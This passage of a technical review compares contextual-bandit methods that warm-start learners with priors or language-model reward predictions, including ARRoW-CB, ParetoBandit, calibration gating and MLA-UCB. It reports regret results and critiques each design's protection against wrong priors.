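In the tests on 524 datasets and ten noise conditions described earlier, ARRoW-CB beat every other method when the labels were clean, except one that used only the warm-start labels and never explored. It did best when a quarter of the labels were shifted to a wrong class, but when all of them were shifted, it did slightly worse than learning from live data alone because it spent some rounds on policies fitted to the misleading labels. Raising ε to 0.1 narrowed this gap. ARRoW-CB was the only method that was best or close to best under every type of noise.

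One of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared with ARRoW-CB pre-trained the bandit on the warm-start examples in the same way as CBLI. ARRoW-CB did about as well as this method or better under every type of noise they plotted. It also beat a version of itself limited to weights of 0 and 1, so the intermediate weights were useful. These tests added artificial errors to labels from ordinary datasets, so they do not show how well ARRoW-CB handles a language model's errors.

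The method is also difficult to combine with LinUCB, because policies with different weights may recommend different arms, and each would need feedback on its own recommendation to keep learning properly. Zhang and colleagues mention an algorithm, CORRAL, that can manage several such learners, but its overhead grows in proportion to the number of learners instead of logarithmically.

ARRoW-CB assumes that live rewards are genuine, so false rewards could lead it to give a good prior too little weight. Zhang and colleagues propose a second algorithm for cases such as machine translation, where the early labels are trustworthy and live feedback is not. It sets aside part of the trusted labels and uses them, instead of live rewards, to choose the weight. It also averages the loss on each source separately, so that a growing number of live rounds does not outweigh the trusted labels. It needs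 a fresh set of these labels each time the number of live rounds doubles, so over 10,000 rounds it divides them into 15 parts. With 10,000 trusted labels, each part has fewer than 700.

### Limited confidence and forgetting

An operator can also limit how much the learner relies on the prior without testing whether the prior is right. ParetoBandit, Taberner-Miller's system for sending prompts to different language models, does this by scaling the prior down to a chosen number of imaginary observations, called the prior's strength, and by gradually forgetting old data.

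Forgetting multiplies both A and b by a factor γ for every round that passes. With γ = 0.997, an observation keeps 37% of its weight after 333 rounds and 5% after 1,000. The estimate A⁻¹b does not change when both shrink together, but the learner becomes less confident in it, so new rewards have more influence. The effect is largest for strong priors:

| Strength of the prior | Live rewards needed to match its weight, without forgetting | With γ = 0.997 |
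|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 461 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,143 |

These figures assume that every live reward comes from the arm in question. When the learner avoids an arm, ParetoBandit doubles that arm's exploration bonus about every 460 rounds. This is far faster than in UCB, but the bonus can grow to only 14 times its original size. With the published α of 0.01 and a prior strength of 1,000, it starts at about 0.002 for an average prompt and cannot rise much above 0.02. An arm that the prior underrates by 0.1 can therefore still go untried.

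Taberner-Miller tested priors of five levels of quality on 1,824 prompts, with three language models as the arms and no limit on spending. Regret was the shortfall from always choosing the best model for each prompt. These are the medians over 20 runs at a prior strength of 1,000:

| Data behind the prior | Median regret |
|---|---|
| All 8,373 training prompts | 55.5 |
| Random sample of 1,680 training prompts | 55.1 |
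| 1,855 general-knowledge questions | 58.3 |
| 1,680 mathematics problems | 60.9 |
| All training prompts, with the scores of the best and worst models swapped | 106.9 |
| No prior | 78.2 |

The small random sample did as well as the full set, so having representative prompts mattered more than having many. Only the inverted prior did harm. Even the mathematics problems helped, although all three models did well on them, so the results gave little evidence of which model was best.

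Lower strength reduced this harm. At strengths of 10, 100 and 1,000, median regret was 78.2, 89.9 and 106.9 with the inverted prior, and 65.2, 61.9 and 55.5 with the good prior. Lower strength therefore also reduced the good prior's benefit, though by less. If we treat these medians as averages and consider only these two priors, a strength of 1,000 is better than a strength of 10 when the chance of an inverted prior is below about 25%.

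This test was lenient. The swap affected Llama and Gemini, whose average scores were 0.793 and 0.932, but left Mistral at its true score of 0.923. Once live rewards had shown that Llama was overrated, the learner could switch to Mistral, which was almost as good as Gemini. Always choosing Mistral would have produced a regret of about 73, less than the median regret from a cold start. The loss could have been much larger if only one model had been good and the prior had underrated it.

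The test does not isolate the effect of forgetting either, because every learner used the same γ. The cold start also used a different α, 0.05 instead of 0.01. Regret varied much less between runs with a prior than without one, and Taberner-Miller treats this as a reliability advantage even when the prior is inverted. But every run with a given prior began with the same data, so low variation with an inverted prior only means that the prior was wrong in the same way each time.

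If rewards stay the same, forgetting permanently limits the precision of the learner's estimates. With γ = 0.997, even the estimate for an arm chosen in every round is no more precise than an average of about 670 rewards. For rewards of 0 or 1, that leaves a standard error of up to 0.02, so the learner never reliably separates two arms whose mean rewards are 0.02 apart. In Taberner-Miller's tuning tests, performance under stable conditions was best without forgetting, but using γ = 0.997 reduced it by less than 0.1%. ParetoBandit's combination of methods has no formal regret guarantee.

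The vaccine experiments by Bayley and colleagues suggest that limiting confidence would help by itself. Using 1,000 labels instead of 10,000 reduced the harm from flipping 70% of the labels by three quarters, but reduced the benefit of clean labels by only a third. An operator could generate 10,000 labels and scale their total weight down to that of 1,000. The estimate would then be more precise than one from 1,000 labels, and live answers could correct it just as quickly.

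### Checking a model's predictions in each round

A language model can also keep making predictions after launch, and the learner can compare them with real rewards. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, the model predicts the reward of the chosen arm before the learner sees the real one. It also predicts the rewards of the other arms, and these predictions enter A and b as if they were observations, but with a weight below 1. The weight in round t is

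w_t = λ × exp(−η × E_t),

where E_t is a running average of the squared prediction errors on chosen arms, λ is the maximum weight and η sets how quickly errors reduce it. Each round contributes 5% to the running average.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini and two datasets. In the first, the learner decides whether to eat a mushroom, gaining 5 points for an edible one and losing 35 for a poisonous one. In the second, it recommends one of five news articles and receives 1 if the user clicked it. Each result is the total regret of a single run of 100 rounds:

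| Use of the language model | Mushrooms | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 | 32 |
| General prompt, constant weight of 0.1 | 295 | 35 |
| General prompt with mushroom descriptions, constant weight of 0.1 | 365 | not tested |
| Prompt about clicks, constant weight of 0.1 | not tested | 26 |
| Prompt about clicks, gated weight | not tested | 33 |

The general prompt asked what reward an unchosen arm would have produced, and it raised regret on both datasets. On the news data, a prompt that asked how likely the user was to click each article reduced regret by 19% compared with using no language model. That result used a constant weight. With gating, regret was slightly higher than without a language model.

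The paper attributes this to gating that was too strict and reduced the weight to below 0.02 by the end. But its reported settings (λ = 0.3 and η = 10) and average error (0.05 to 0.08) imply a weight between 0.13 and 0.18. If these figures are right, the gated version gave the predictions more weight than the constant version did, so strictness cannot explain its poor result. A difference of seven clicks in one run could also be due to chance.

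Gating might have helped on the mushroom dataset, where the model's predictions for the same arm jumped between −35 and +5. A single error of 40 points would have reduced the model's weight to practically zero for the rest of the run. The paper reports no gated run on that dataset, so it doesn't test gating with clearly harmful predictions.

The formula also has weaknesses that better settings would not remove. It lowers the weight of the predictions when outcomes are hard to predict, even if the model's probabilities are perfect. When a user has a 50% chance of clicking, the correct prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, which reduces the weight from 0.3 to 0.025. Before the first check, E is zero and the predictions have their maximum weight. Finally, the learner can check predictions only for arms it chooses. If the model underrates an arm so much that the learner never chooses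 it, the mistake has no effect on E, and each round adds another falsely low reward to that arm's data.

*LLM-PriorCB* uses a language model only before launch, to set a prior for each action. After that, LinUCB learns only from real rewards. In tests on film recommendations (MovieLens) and tasks for AI assistants (GAIA), the method had lower regret than LinUCB without a prior, CBLI, and a language model that chose actions directly. The abstract mentions no test with deliberately wrong priors. The method's regret guarantee requires an exploration bonus large enough to cover any errors in the priors, so an operator who wants that guarantee needs to know roughly how wrong the priors could be, much as with MIN-UCB.

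### Predictions whose bias cancels

A model's predictions can be useful even if they are far too high or too low. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (2025) proposes MLA-UCB, which obtains predicted rewards, called surrogates, for live users and for a large pool of other users. It corrects the average of the real rewards using the difference between the two sets of predictions.

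Suppose 100 live users received an email and 50% of them donated. The model had predicted 78% for these users and predicts 80% for 10,000 others from the same population. The live users were apparently slightly less likely to donate than average, so adding the 2-point difference between the predictions raises the estimate from 50% to 52%. The model overestimates donations by nearly 30 percentage points, but this error affects both predictions and cancels in the difference.

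MLA-UCB therefore tolerates a bias of any size. Its benefit depends on the correlation ρ between predicted and real rewards for the same arm. With a very large pool and the best correction factor, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² of its original value. A correlation of 0.2 reduces the live trials needed for a given precision by only 4%, compared with 25% at 0.5 and 81% at 0.9. MLA-UCB's proven regret bound is never worse than the lower bound for learners without surrogates, and is strictly better if the correlation is nonzero for at least one inferior arm.

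MLA-UCB does not use the model's ranking of the arms. If the model correctly ranks the four email styles but makes the same prediction for every donor who receives a given style, the correlation within each style is zero and the predictions do not help. The learner also needs live trials of an arm before it can correct that arm's average, so surrogates do not prevent the early mistakes of a cold start. Ignoring the ranking protects the learner when the ranking is wrong, but it also gives up the main advantage of a warm start.

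For the bias to cancel, the pool must also resemble the live users. If the model overrates donations by 30 points among pensioners and by 10 among students, and the pool contains more pensioners than the campaign does, part of the bias remains. Other uses of predictions lack this correction. *Learning with Incomplete Context* (Yan, Zhang and Guo, 2026) uses a pretrained model to fill in missing facts about the context, and its regret bound contains an additional term for the quality of that model.

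### The designs compared

| Design | Information needed | Protection from a wrong prior | Cost when the prior is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIN-UCB | A correct limit on each arm's bias | Regret of the same order as plain UCB | Small with a tight limit, but a loose limit wastes the data |
| ARRoW-CB | Live rewards from random choices | Close to the same learner without a warm start | Random choices throughout the campaign |
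| ParetoBandit | A prior strength and a forgetting rate | No guarantee; an inverted prior raised regret by up to 37% | A smaller benefit at low strength, and less precise estimates |
| Calibration gating | A prediction for every arm in each round | No guarantee, and no test with clearly harmful predictions | More regret than with a constant weight in the one test |
| *LLM-PriorCB* | Text descriptions; for the guarantee, a limit on the prior's error | Average regret tends to zero | Little, since there is no separate check |
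| MLA-UCB | Predictions for live users and for a similar pool | Bias of any size cancels | The model's ranking of the arms goes unused |

Protection adds far fewer mistakes when the learner can see what every option would have earned, as in the vaccine survey. An operator could then run both a warm-started and a cold-started learner and gradually shift towards whichever has the better record. Hedge, a standard method for combining recommendations, makes on average at most about 19 more mistakes in 1,000 rounds than the better of the two. If the cold-started learner made 400 mistakes, the 32% increase that Bayley and colleagues measured with 70% flips would mean 128 more.
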